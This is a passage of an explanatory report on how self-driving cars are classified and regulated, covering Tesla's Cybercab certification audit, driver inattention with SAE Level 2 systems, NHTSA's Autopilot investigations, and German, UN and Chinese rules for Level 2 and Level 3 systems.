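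The third Texas condition, which requires compliance with federal law, links the two declarations. If NHTSA found the Cybercab's certificate false, Tesla's statement to Texas would also be in doubt. But the condition refers to the driving system, not the whole vehicle, so Tesla could argue that a missing brake pedal does not make the statement untrue.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened the audit, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certificate, particularly how far Tesla relied on its decision that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

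On 10 September NHTSA followed up with a Special Order, a legal demand for sworn answers to 21 requests. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla faces penalties of up to $139 million if it does not answer fully and truthfully. The law forbids a maker to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect", so a maker can break the law even if it believes the certificate is true.

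One standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes, and the Cybercab has none. NHTSA also asked about mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them might violate a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. According to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026), Tesla answered, but the public version of its response contains only one sentence, which calls the entire file confidential business information. The Daily Car News' *Tesla expands driverless Cybercab service to Dallas, its second city* (2026) reported that the audit was still pending when the service reached Dallas in November, and that Tesla had not publicly explained how the car complies.

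Tesla will probably argue that a rule written for human drivers does not apply to a car that has none. The argument has some merit, since a brake pedal is useless without someone to press it, and NHTSA anticipated it by asking Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable. But Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency is already rewriting the standards on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and has said that the existing ones stay in force until it finishes. NHTSA would have less need to remove the brake-pedal requirement for driverless cars if it had never applied to them. Regulators sometimes amend a rule only to clear up doubt, however, so the rewriting does not settle the question, and a court may have to decide it.

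### Zoox and the 2,500-vehicle cap

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had already tried self-certification. It certified its vehicle, which has two benches facing each other and no driving controls, as compliant, then withdrew the claim after NHTSA investigated. It then asked for an exemption, which it received in July 2026 (Roy, 2026, *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service*).

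An exemption lets a maker sell or operate vehicles that do not meet specified parts of the standards, but the maker must establish a legal ground for it. According to a Federal Register notice, one ground is that a standard would keep a vehicle off the market even though the vehicle is at least as safe overall as those that comply. NHTSA must publish the application, invite comments and make formal findings. Zoox needed relief from parts of eight standards, according to NHTSA's request for comments in March (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox's petition was dated August 2025, and the whole process took about eleven months.

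Exemptions of this kind are also capped. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) notes that Zoox asked to put up to 2,500 vehicles into service in each 12-month period for two years, a maximum of 5,000. A maker whose vehicles comply with the standards has no such limit.

This is much of the reason self-certification appeals to Tesla. Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the million, and the company argues that the car already complies and so needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas list would fit under the cap, but Tesla registered them in about twelve weeks, a rate of about 4,800 a year.

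Zoox's experience also suggests that a failed certificate need not end a company's plans, since Zoox withdrew its claim and still got its exemption. The U.S. Department of Transportation has proposed to let exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. The change may be sensible, since there is no benefit in scrapping a safe car because of when it was built. But it would also make it less risky for a company to build a large fleet before asking for an exemption.

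### Doubts about capability, and the case for checking afterwards

In Roy's report, Michael Brooks, who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says the Cybercab does not comply with the federal standards under any reasonable reading. Bryant Walker Smith says in the same report that no public information suggests Tesla is close to running an automated system safely and reliably across the range of conditions that a car without controls would need to handle. Former Tesla employees who had trained the software told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres.

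Tesla says its software is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Its Austin service had operated without a fatal accident, but that record is too short to prove much. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that the fleet had driven one million miles unsupervised. Americans drive very roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so average human drivers would also cover a million miles without a death about 99% of the time. Critics have little public evidence either. Austin had logged ten incidents or complaints about Tesla's autonomous vehicles since June 2025, seven of them about safety, including a failure to yield at a crosswalk and a car going the wrong way down a street.

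Even if Smith is right, the Cybercab may still be SAE Level 4, because the level depends on design intent. His doubts matter more for the Texas statements that each vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure. Those are claims about performance, which evidence from the road could disprove.

There is a reasonable case for waiting for that evidence. TxDMV argues that an operator is best placed to know about its own vehicles, so a regulator reviewing an application would rely heavily on the operator's data anyway. Prior approval delays good vehicles along with bad ones. Some faults also come to light quickly once cars are in service. Within three weeks of the Cybercab launch, NHTSA had received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency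 opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate.

Enforcement after the fact works best for faults that are frequent and visible. A weak fallback is neither, because the system may need it only once in many thousands of trips, and the first sign of trouble could be a serious crash. Enforcement also has to be fast. Koopman warned in September that Tesla might adopt a "creative interpretation" of the rules and "flood the market" while regulators spent years resolving the dispute. The fleet is still small, but the Texas list grew more than twentyfold during the federal audit.

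### One company, two levels

The Cybercab runs a version of FSD, which Tesla declares as SAE Level 2 in its customers' cars. Tesla also runs the Model Y in its SAE Level 4 fleet, even though it declares the same model as Level 2 when customers drive it.

Both declarations can be correct, because J3016 classifies features rather than code. Suppose the software encounters a blocked lane that it cannot interpret. In a customer's car it might sound an alert and leave the driver to steer around the obstacle, while in the fleet it might pull over and stop by itself. The two versions could share nearly all their code and still differ in whether the driver or the system performs the fallback. The fleet version can also have a narrower operational design domain, such as parts of one city in good weather, and a company can maintain every car.

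To test the fleet's declaration, an investigator would look at what happens when the system fails and nobody can reach the car remotely. If the car comes to a safe stop, that supports SAE Level 4. If logs or staff instructions show that the cars rely on remote employees for the fallback, the feature is SAE Level 3 under J3016. Tesla would then lose its exemption from needing a licensed human driver, which Texas grants only to vehicles at SAE Levels 4 and 5. Crash figures are weaker evidence of the level, though they may be strong evidence that the cars are unsafe.

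It is still unclear whether Tesla intends to make the same feature driverless in customers' cars. Design documents and release plans would be the best evidence. If an update made those cars driverless with little other change, that would count against the SAE Level 2 declaration, whereas needing new hardware or a newly designed fallback would support it.

Neither regulator is known to have asked for this evidence. The Texas form has no place for it, and the federal questions reported so far are about the car's equipment.

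Texas would not require authorisation for a Cybercab that an individual owns and uses personally. Tesla says customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of 2026, though Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers will not be able to use them. The six conditions would still apply to the car, but nobody would have to sign a statement that it met them, and the owner, not Tesla, would receive any traffic citations.

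## Drivers who treat SAE Level 2 as more than assistance

A Tesla owner who switches on FSD must watch the road and step in without waiting for a warning, which nobody in a Cybercab has to do. Watching gets duller as the software improves, and a driver who has not touched the wheel for a month will probably watch less closely than one who had to grab it this morning. The declared level and the driver's legal responsibility stay the same.

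### Why fewer failures need not mean fewer crashes

Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, wrecked his Tesla on a residential street with FSD engaged and his children in the back seat, according to Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*. He had made the same drive hundreds of times. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in *Uber's former head of self-driving almost died using Tesla's FSD*, he argues that the danger lies with a machine that almost always works, because one that fails constantly keeps its driver alert and a perfect one needs no oversight.

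Some simple arithmetic shows when he is right. Suppose the software gets into serious trouble f times per mile, and the driver fails to rescue it in a share m of those cases. The crash rate per mile is then

f × m

In early 2017, Uber's test drivers had to take over about once every 200 miles to prevent a serious accident, according to Fortune (2017). If a driver missed one in 1,000 of those moments (an invented figure, like the rest of this example), the car would crash every 200,000 miles. If better software then reduced the need for takeovers to once every 5,000 miles, a driver who missed one in 40 would crash just as often as before, and a driver who missed one in 20 would crash twice as often. Inattention can therefore cancel a 25-fold improvement in the software. But a driver who missed only one in 100 would crash every 500,000 miles, so whether better software reduces crashes depends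 on how quickly attention falls as reliability rises.

### What drivers do after a month

Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) measured this change in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For four weeks, ten volunteers drove a loaned Volvo with Pilot Assist, an SAE Level 2 system, and ten drove a loaned Range Rover with only adaptive cruise control, which is SAE Level 1. The researchers used video to see how often drivers took both hands off the wheel or turned to a phone or the car's controls.

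At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as without it. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using it as at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The sample is small and covers one SAE Level 2 system, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may still be watching the road. But because the study followed the same people over time, the change is hard to attribute to careless drivers choosing automation.

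Earlier MIT work was more reassuring. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Lex Fridman and colleagues (2019) recorded about 323,000 miles of everyday driving in Teslas, roughly 35% of them with Autopilot engaged. They studied the moments when drivers took back control and found that they generally noticed difficult situations and responded in time. But these drivers were early adopters, and they had plenty of practice because the software often needed help. Krikorian's argument would predict this good record for a machine that fails regularly.

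A later MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021), examined drivers' glances on 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off on a highway. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than with it off. Of their non-driving glances down or towards the centre screen, 22% lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 65 mph travels about 58 metres. None of these occasions was an emergency, so the study can't show how many of those glances would have led to a crash.

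### The driver behind the "95%"

The 95% in the headline of TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) is one driver's estimate, not a survey result. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver with a 2026 Model Y, told the San Francisco Chronicle that he relies on the system about 95% of the time.

The president of the insurer Lemonade wrote on social media in March 2026 that half of its customers who use FSD let it drive 90 to 100% of the time, according to Tesla North's *50% of Tesla FSD Users on Lemonade Insurance are Now Fully Autonomous* (2026). The figure is the company's own, and Lemonade's customers may not be typical of Tesla owners.

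Neither figure measures attention, since a driver could use FSD for every mile and watch the road throughout. The reasons people give for using it are more worrying. InsideEVs' *Tesla Ubers With Full Self-Driving Are Basically Temu-Grade Robotaxis* reports that Reuters spoke to 11 other ride-hailing drivers who used FSD at work, and they said it reduced fatigue and let them work longer hours. If supervising FSD is less tiring than driving, they may be able to work a little longer safely, but they may also be less tired because they are supervising less.

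Hashimi's Uber score, which tracks braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98% with the Model Y. That suggests a smoother ride, but it is little evidence of whether he was ready to intervene. Drivers can also choose among five profiles for how FSD behaves in traffic, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", and all five have the same declared level.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA has investigated what happens when driver supervision fails, mainly in Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler SAE Level 2 system. Autopilot combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. An early investigation followed a May 2016 crash in which a Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing its path. NHTSA closed the investigation without identifying a defect trend, but said it had not concluded that no defect existed.

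NHTSA opened a second investigation after Teslas struck emergency vehicles, and expanded it in June 2022. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle's fault or Autopilot not being in use. Those 489 included 75 crashes involving FSD beta. The other 467 fell into three types.

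| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None recorded |
| The driver cancelled the steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on | 111 | None recorded |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for at least ten seconds in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

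At 65 mph, a car travels about 145 metres in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs roughly 105 metres to stop, so five seconds is usually enough to avoid even a stationary obstacle. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with usable data on braking and steering, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks, which at the time mainly detected small movements of the steering wheel. NHTSA found that drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". It also found that when a driver steered a little by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas other makers' SAE Level 2 systems paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It concluded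 that Tesla was an outlier in combining a weak check on attention with a system that drivers could use so freely.

The investigation can't show how common inattention is among Autopilot users, because drivers who looked up in time don't appear in a sample of crashes. It also can't show whether Autopilot raises the overall crash rate. The data Tesla receives automatically comes mostly from crashes that fire an air bag or similar device, and air bags fire in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. NHTSA based its defect finding on a pattern of avoidable crashes that Tesla could have foreseen, which didn't require a crash rate.

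NHTSA did not challenge Tesla's declaration that Autopilot was SAE Level 2. The declaration spared Tesla the duties that apply to makers of automated driving systems, but it also gave NHTSA a standard for judging Autopilot. A Level 2 system needs constant supervision by the driver, so its maker has to provide controls good enough to ensure that supervision.

### The recall and the inquiry into it

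In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads with any version of Autopilot. The recall was a software update, and Tesla agreed to it without accepting NHTSA's analysis, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla issues OTA recall to improve Autopilot safeguards*.

Tesla's update enlarged the warnings on some models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It made the attention checks stricter just after a driver engaged Autopilot, and near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also offered a setting that made it more obvious when the automated steering had switched off.

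NHTSA closed its investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists nine as frontal crashes, six as involving loss of grip and five as involving accidental cancellation of the steering assistance. The new setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also changed how sensitive one of the new attention checks was since releasing it.

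Twenty crashes among two million cars prove little without mileage figures. NHTSA's own test is stronger evidence. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver. The update was meant to reach the sort of driver who covers the camera, but the test does not show how well the update works when the camera is uncovered.

By January 2026 the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or nearly 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure drivers' attention. NHTSA has announced no result from its inquiry, which appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

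A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how FSD should warn drivers when its cameras can't see well. It covers more than 3 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, FSD either missed the problem or alerted the driver too late to react. Under J3016, an SAE Level 2 driver has to notice trouble without being told, but the agency is still examining the late warnings as a possible defect. That seems right if drivers have come to rely on the warnings.

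### Crash reports that count different things

NHTSA's crash-reporting order is a poor tool for comparing supervised cars with driverless ones, because companies must report more kinds of crash at SAE Level 3 and above. In its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency says it made the reporting criteria for those levels stricter to account for the higher level of automation.

Suppose an SAE Level 4 fleet and an SAE Level 2 fleet drive the same distance on the same roads, and each has 100 crashes with the system engaged. In each fleet, 10 crashes set off an air bag, another 20 require a tow truck but nothing worse, another 40 only cause more than $1,000 of damage, and 30 are too minor to report. The Level 4 operator must report 70 crashes, but the Level 2 maker must report only the 10 that set off an air bag. If the maker never hears about two of those, it reports eight. In this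 invented example, the Level 4 fleet reports almost nine times as many crashes even though the two fleets are equally safe.

Missing reports are a problem at SAE Level 2. Most of the cars belong to private owners, and some can't send crash data to the maker, so NHTSA warns that a company may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars send crash data automatically can therefore look worse than a competitor that relies on complaints. Missing reports lower the crash total for SAE Level 2, but the fleet is much larger than those at higher levels, which raises the total. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the published counts.

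The 2025 amendment widened the gap between the levels. Before it took effect on 16 June, companies also had to report an SAE Level 2 crash if its only serious consequence was a towed vehicle. The amendment kept that duty only for SAE Level 3 and above. For those higher levels, it exempted many minor crashes by adding the $1,000 damage threshold. It also extended the one-day reporting deadline to five days, as Mondaq notes, and ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. These changes spare companies some pointless paperwork, but a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars. The NHTSA order runs for three years from April 2025.

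A fairer comparison would count only crashes that are reportable at both levels, such as those in which an air bag deploys, and divide them by miles driven on similar roads. It would still depend on prompt, complete reports and on the declared level. NHTSA is investigating Tesla for repeatedly filing its Autopilot and FSD crash reports late, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla over delayed crash reports tied to driver-assistance systems*. NHTSA also sorts crashes by the type of system the company says was engaged, so a company that declares too low a level also has fewer crashes to report.

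### The test operator in Tempe

The same supervision problem has also caused a death during testing of a system designed for a higher level of automation. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had sent test cars to Arizona after a dispute with California over permits. The company intended the system to become driverless, which made it SAE Level 4 by design intent, although an employee sat behind the wheel to take over.

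The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

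The board found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate supervision contributed. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and it had recently cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator's job was much like that of a Tesla owner using FSD, even though the two systems have different SAE levels. The main difference is that Uber employed its operator, and an employer can train its test staff, limit their shifts, put two people in each car and dismiss anyone who watches television. Tesla has far less control over its customers, but Uber made little use of the control it had. A permit for an SAE Level 4 test protects the public only if someone checks how the company manages its operators.

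### Whose fault it is, and what a camera can enforce

After NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, the analyst Karl Brauer said that "if people behind the wheel aren't attentive, it's not the technology's fault". Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, replied that the agency had accepted Tesla's position and overlooked the company's aggressive marketing.

Brauer has a point, because Tesla repeatedly tells drivers that they must supervise, and sometimes the driver's actions alone explain a crash. In 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother. Some suspected the self-driving software, but federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

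Blaming the driver settles who should pay or face charges, but a safety regulator also has to prevent future crashes. If ordinary drivers predictably stop watching the road after a month of smooth driving, the manufacturer can expect this and design for it. The driver and the design can both be at fault, as the jury found in the $243 million case over Enhanced Autopilot.

Drivers can learn to satisfy a car's attention warnings without paying more attention, which weakens one of the stronger defences of SAE Level 2, that the car can make the driver pay attention. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the IIHS (2024) studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, and most stopped within a few seconds because the driver nudged the wheel. Warnings escalated less often as the weeks went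 by, but the drivers also looked away and did other things more, because they had learned when a warning would come and how to silence it. People who approve an AI agent's requests can fall into a similar habit.

That study tested checks on the steering wheel. TechSpot reports that Tesla now uses a camera inside the car to check whether the driver is watching the road. This check is much harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel, but it still can't detect daydreaming. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face forward with eyes on the road and still be mentally "a million miles away".

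Monitoring may still be useful, even though Cummings's objection shows that it is imperfect. A driver who is daydreaming with eyes on the road will probably react sooner than one who is reading a text message. In the simple model above, a good camera would lower m, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. A larger problem is that the maker decides how strict the camera is. Strict monitoring annoys customers, and a company can relax it with a software update while the declared level stays at SAE Level 2. A regulator that relies on monitoring to keep drivers as attentive as the declared level requires needs to test the monitoring, and test it again after each major update.

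It could also use data that Tesla already collects. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for the number of attention warnings and the miles driven with Autopilot, month by month from January 2021, and for the number of drivers who had lost access for ignoring warnings. A rise in warnings per mile as the software improved would be good evidence of drift. A fall would be harder to interpret, since Mueller's drivers also set off fewer serious warnings as they paid less attention. Video from a sample of consenting drivers could help show whether a fall meant more attention or less.

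## Germany and China: the line between SAE Level 2 and SAE Level 3

A driver who watches a film while an SAE Level 2 system steers is misusing the car. With an SAE Level 3 system engaged, the same driver may be doing nothing wrong, because the system monitors the road, but the driver must take over when the system requests it. After a crash, a court may have to determine whether the driver was still allowed to look away at a particular second or was already required to take over.

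### The right to look away

Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, has let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system drives, as long as they stay alert enough to take over. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to. Even without a prompt, they must do so when they notice, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, for example because the car has left the motorway.

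The Act does not set a number of seconds within which the driver must react. According to a paper from the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), the driver must react "without culpable hesitation", which depends on the facts of each case. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver.

The Act's phrase "highly or fully automated" driving can mislead readers who know the SAE scale. In the Act it means SAE Level 3, whereas SAE International uses "high" for Level 4 and "full" for Level 5. A government bill from January 2026 would replace the phrase with "automated", according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the parliament's research service.

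Under German law, SAE Level 3 moves some of the risk to the maker, but probably less than people suggest when they say that the maker becomes liable. The car's keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but drivers can escape liability by showing that they took proper care. The car must record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps to establish whether the driver took proper care. The insurer can then try to recover its money from the maker, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove.

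### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

The technical rules come from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive on motorways and similar roads. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the later version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

Suppose a car is travelling at 95 km/h, or about 26 metres per second, while the driver reads. The system detects roadworks where the lane markings disappear, and it cannot continue through them.

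| Time after the request | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ask the driver to take over, and stop any film or other distraction on the car's own screens |
| By 4 seconds | Make the warning more insistent |
| Up to at least 10 seconds | Keep driving, slowing down or braking for obstacles if necessary |
| From 10 seconds | If the driver has not responded, begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" that brings the car to a stop |
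| About 17 seconds | In this example, reach a standstill with the hazard lights on |

The car covers about 264 metres in the first ten seconds. It needs another 87 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, the hardest braking the system should normally aim for in this manoeuvre, so the whole sequence takes about 350 metres. When the system knows in advance it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If an obstacle appears within those 350 metres, the system has to brake or steer around it, because it is still driving.

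If there is a severe fault, the system may begin stopping the car immediately, without waiting the ten-second minimum. A system that can change lanes should head for the safest place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. One that cannot will stop in its own lane, which is unsafe on a motorway and is one reason the driver's response still matters. The car must not move off again by itself, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

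The system also has to check that the driver is available to respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the previous 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it warns the driver, and within another 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. The driver is allowed to read, but a driver who fell asleep, like the one in the earlier traffic-jam example, should trigger a takeover request within about 45 seconds.

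### The rules for driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The version published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force in September 2024 and treats these systems as SAE Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the systems' warnings are meant to keep the driver's attention on the road.

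Above 10 km/h, the system must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. It must strengthen the warning within three more seconds and, if the driver still does not respond, begin to bring the car to a safe stop within another ten. The stop must therefore begin no more than 18 seconds after the driver looks away. A similar sequence applies to drivers who take their hands off the wheel. If the car begins such a stop more than once, the maker must have designed the system to lock the driver out for the rest of the journey.

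Makers must also report to the approval authority any crash that sets off an air bag or injures someone badly enough to need medical help. At least once a year, they must report how far their cars have travelled with the system active, a figure that is missing from the American crash data.

Both regulations require type approval before sale. The maker submits documents and a sample vehicle, a technical service tests the car, and a national authority decides whether to approve it. The maker still effectively declares a level by choosing which regulation to apply under, and section 1a of the German Act also requires a binding statement that an SAE Level 3 car meets the law's conditions. But someone outside the company examines the claim, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

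The regulations also ease the problem of design intent. A tester doesn't need to know the company's plans to time how long a car lets its driver look away. A system that let the driver read for a minute would fail Regulation 171, whatever its maker called it. The test can't reveal that a company hopes to remove the supervision later. But the maker has to notify the authority of any modification to the approved type, and the authority can demand new tests. This requirement covers drift caused by software updates much better than drift caused by drivers' habits.

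### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot was the first SAE Level 3 system with an internationally valid type approval. Mercedes-Benz says it received its German certification in 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's motor vehicle authority, granted the German approval. DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* reported that the approval initially allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and that Mercedes counted more than 13,100 kilometres of suitable German motorway.

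Drivers could use the system only when the car was in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle and the temperature was above 4°C, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland. Once the system was on, the driver could watch a film, make a phone call or work on a laptop. In December 2024 Mercedes announced approval for speeds up to 95 km/h, which is much slower than many German drivers travel. The car still had to be in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

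BMW obtained the KBA's only other SAE Level 3 approval, for a system in its 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h. Both companies charged about €6,000 for the option. Neither has published how many it sold.

In January 2026 Mercedes presented a revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, and said that it would not fit SAE Level 3 systems to new cars for the time being. BMW also announced that it would drop its Level 3 system from the 7 Series and return to SAE Level 2. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, will almost certainly not return in this generation of the S-Class, and that Mercedes has given no date for bringing Level 3 back. Germany's law and approval procedure are still in place, but the S-Class, which introduced Drive Pilot, no longer offers the best-known product they were written for.

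### Why makers stop at "Level 2++"

Mercedes now offers what it calls a "Level 2++" system. SAE International's standard has neither this level nor the more common "Level 2+". Systems with either label are legally SAE Level 2. Carmakers use the labels for driver assistance that works in more situations, including on city streets, while the driver supervises.

These labels may be popular because makers want to sell nearly automated driving without the duties of SAE Level 3. Makers do have this incentive, since the driver has to catch the system's mistakes at SAE Level 2. A company is unlikely to advertise this motive, so the reasons companies give for stopping at SAE Level 2 deserve some suspicion.

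Even so, a wish to avoid responsibility explains these two cases poorly. Mercedes and BMW had already gone through approval and accepted the duties before they withdrew. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is also developing a new SAE Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and testing a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi. A company that mainly wanted to avoid responsibility would be unlikely to work on an SAE Level 4 taxi.

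Cost and low demand are a better explanation. According to German press reports cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, BMW blamed a mismatch between cost and demand, and pointed to expensive sensors and computers and to the limited conditions in which the system worked. Drive Pilot used more than 35 sensors, and Mercedes-Benz considered lidar, which measures distance with laser light, essential for SAE Level 3.

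Drive Pilot's narrow operating conditions raise its cost per hour of use. As an invented example, suppose an owner spends 100 hours a year on motorways, keeps the car for four years, and can use Drive Pilot for a fifth of that time. The owner gets 80 hours of use for €6,000, or €75 an hour. A system that worked for four-fifths of the time at the same price would cost about €19 an hour. This would explain why Mercedes is aiming for 130 km/h instead of selling the old system more cheaply.

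However, cost and legal duty partly overlap. An SAE Level 3 system has to keep the car safe for at least ten seconds after most faults, which takes backup hardware that a supervised system can do without. Part of what BMW calls cost is therefore spending to meet the legal duty. But that spending keeps the car safe when nobody is watching, so a lighter rule would save the money only by making the car less safe.

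Carmakers and industry groups also complain about regulation, mostly that it varies between countries. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude from studies and industry statements that the largest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules, which stops companies from selling enough cars outside Germany.

The German evidence therefore favours cost, demand and narrow conditions as explanations. It is less informative about companies that never applied for SAE Level 3 approval, since they may have held back partly to avoid the duties that come with it. Whatever its reasons, a company that designs a system for a supervising driver and declares it as SAE Level 2 has declared it correctly, even if it calls the system "Level 2+" or "Level 2++".

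### China after the Xiaomi crash

German press reports describe Mercedes's "Level 2++" as especially successful in China, where advanced driver assistance is a major selling point. China has its own automation scale, the national standard GB/T 40429-2021, which took effect in March 2022 and has six levels that closely follow SAE International's. It calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance", which is more accurate than most of the names used in advertisements.

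On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The assistance system was driving at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle at roadworks. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning.

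At 116 km/h a car covers between 65 and 130 metres in that time. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 125 metres to stop, so a driver who relied on the warning would have had little or no chance of stopping in time. An SAE Level 2 driver isn't supposed to rely on the warning and should have been watching for the roadworks. A system approved under Regulation 157 would itself have had to keep driving after the warning and brake for the barrier.

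China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which approves car models for sale, called in carmakers on 16 April, 18 days after the crash. It told them to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", and to stop using customers to test unfinished systems. It also tightened control over software updates. California's case over Tesla's marketing took longer, more than two years from accusation to decision, but the regulator there had to prove its claims before a judge.

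In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027. The draft set safety requirements and tests for these systems, which GB/T 40429 only classifies. Like Regulation 171, the draft required the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes and to respond when the driver stopped paying attention.

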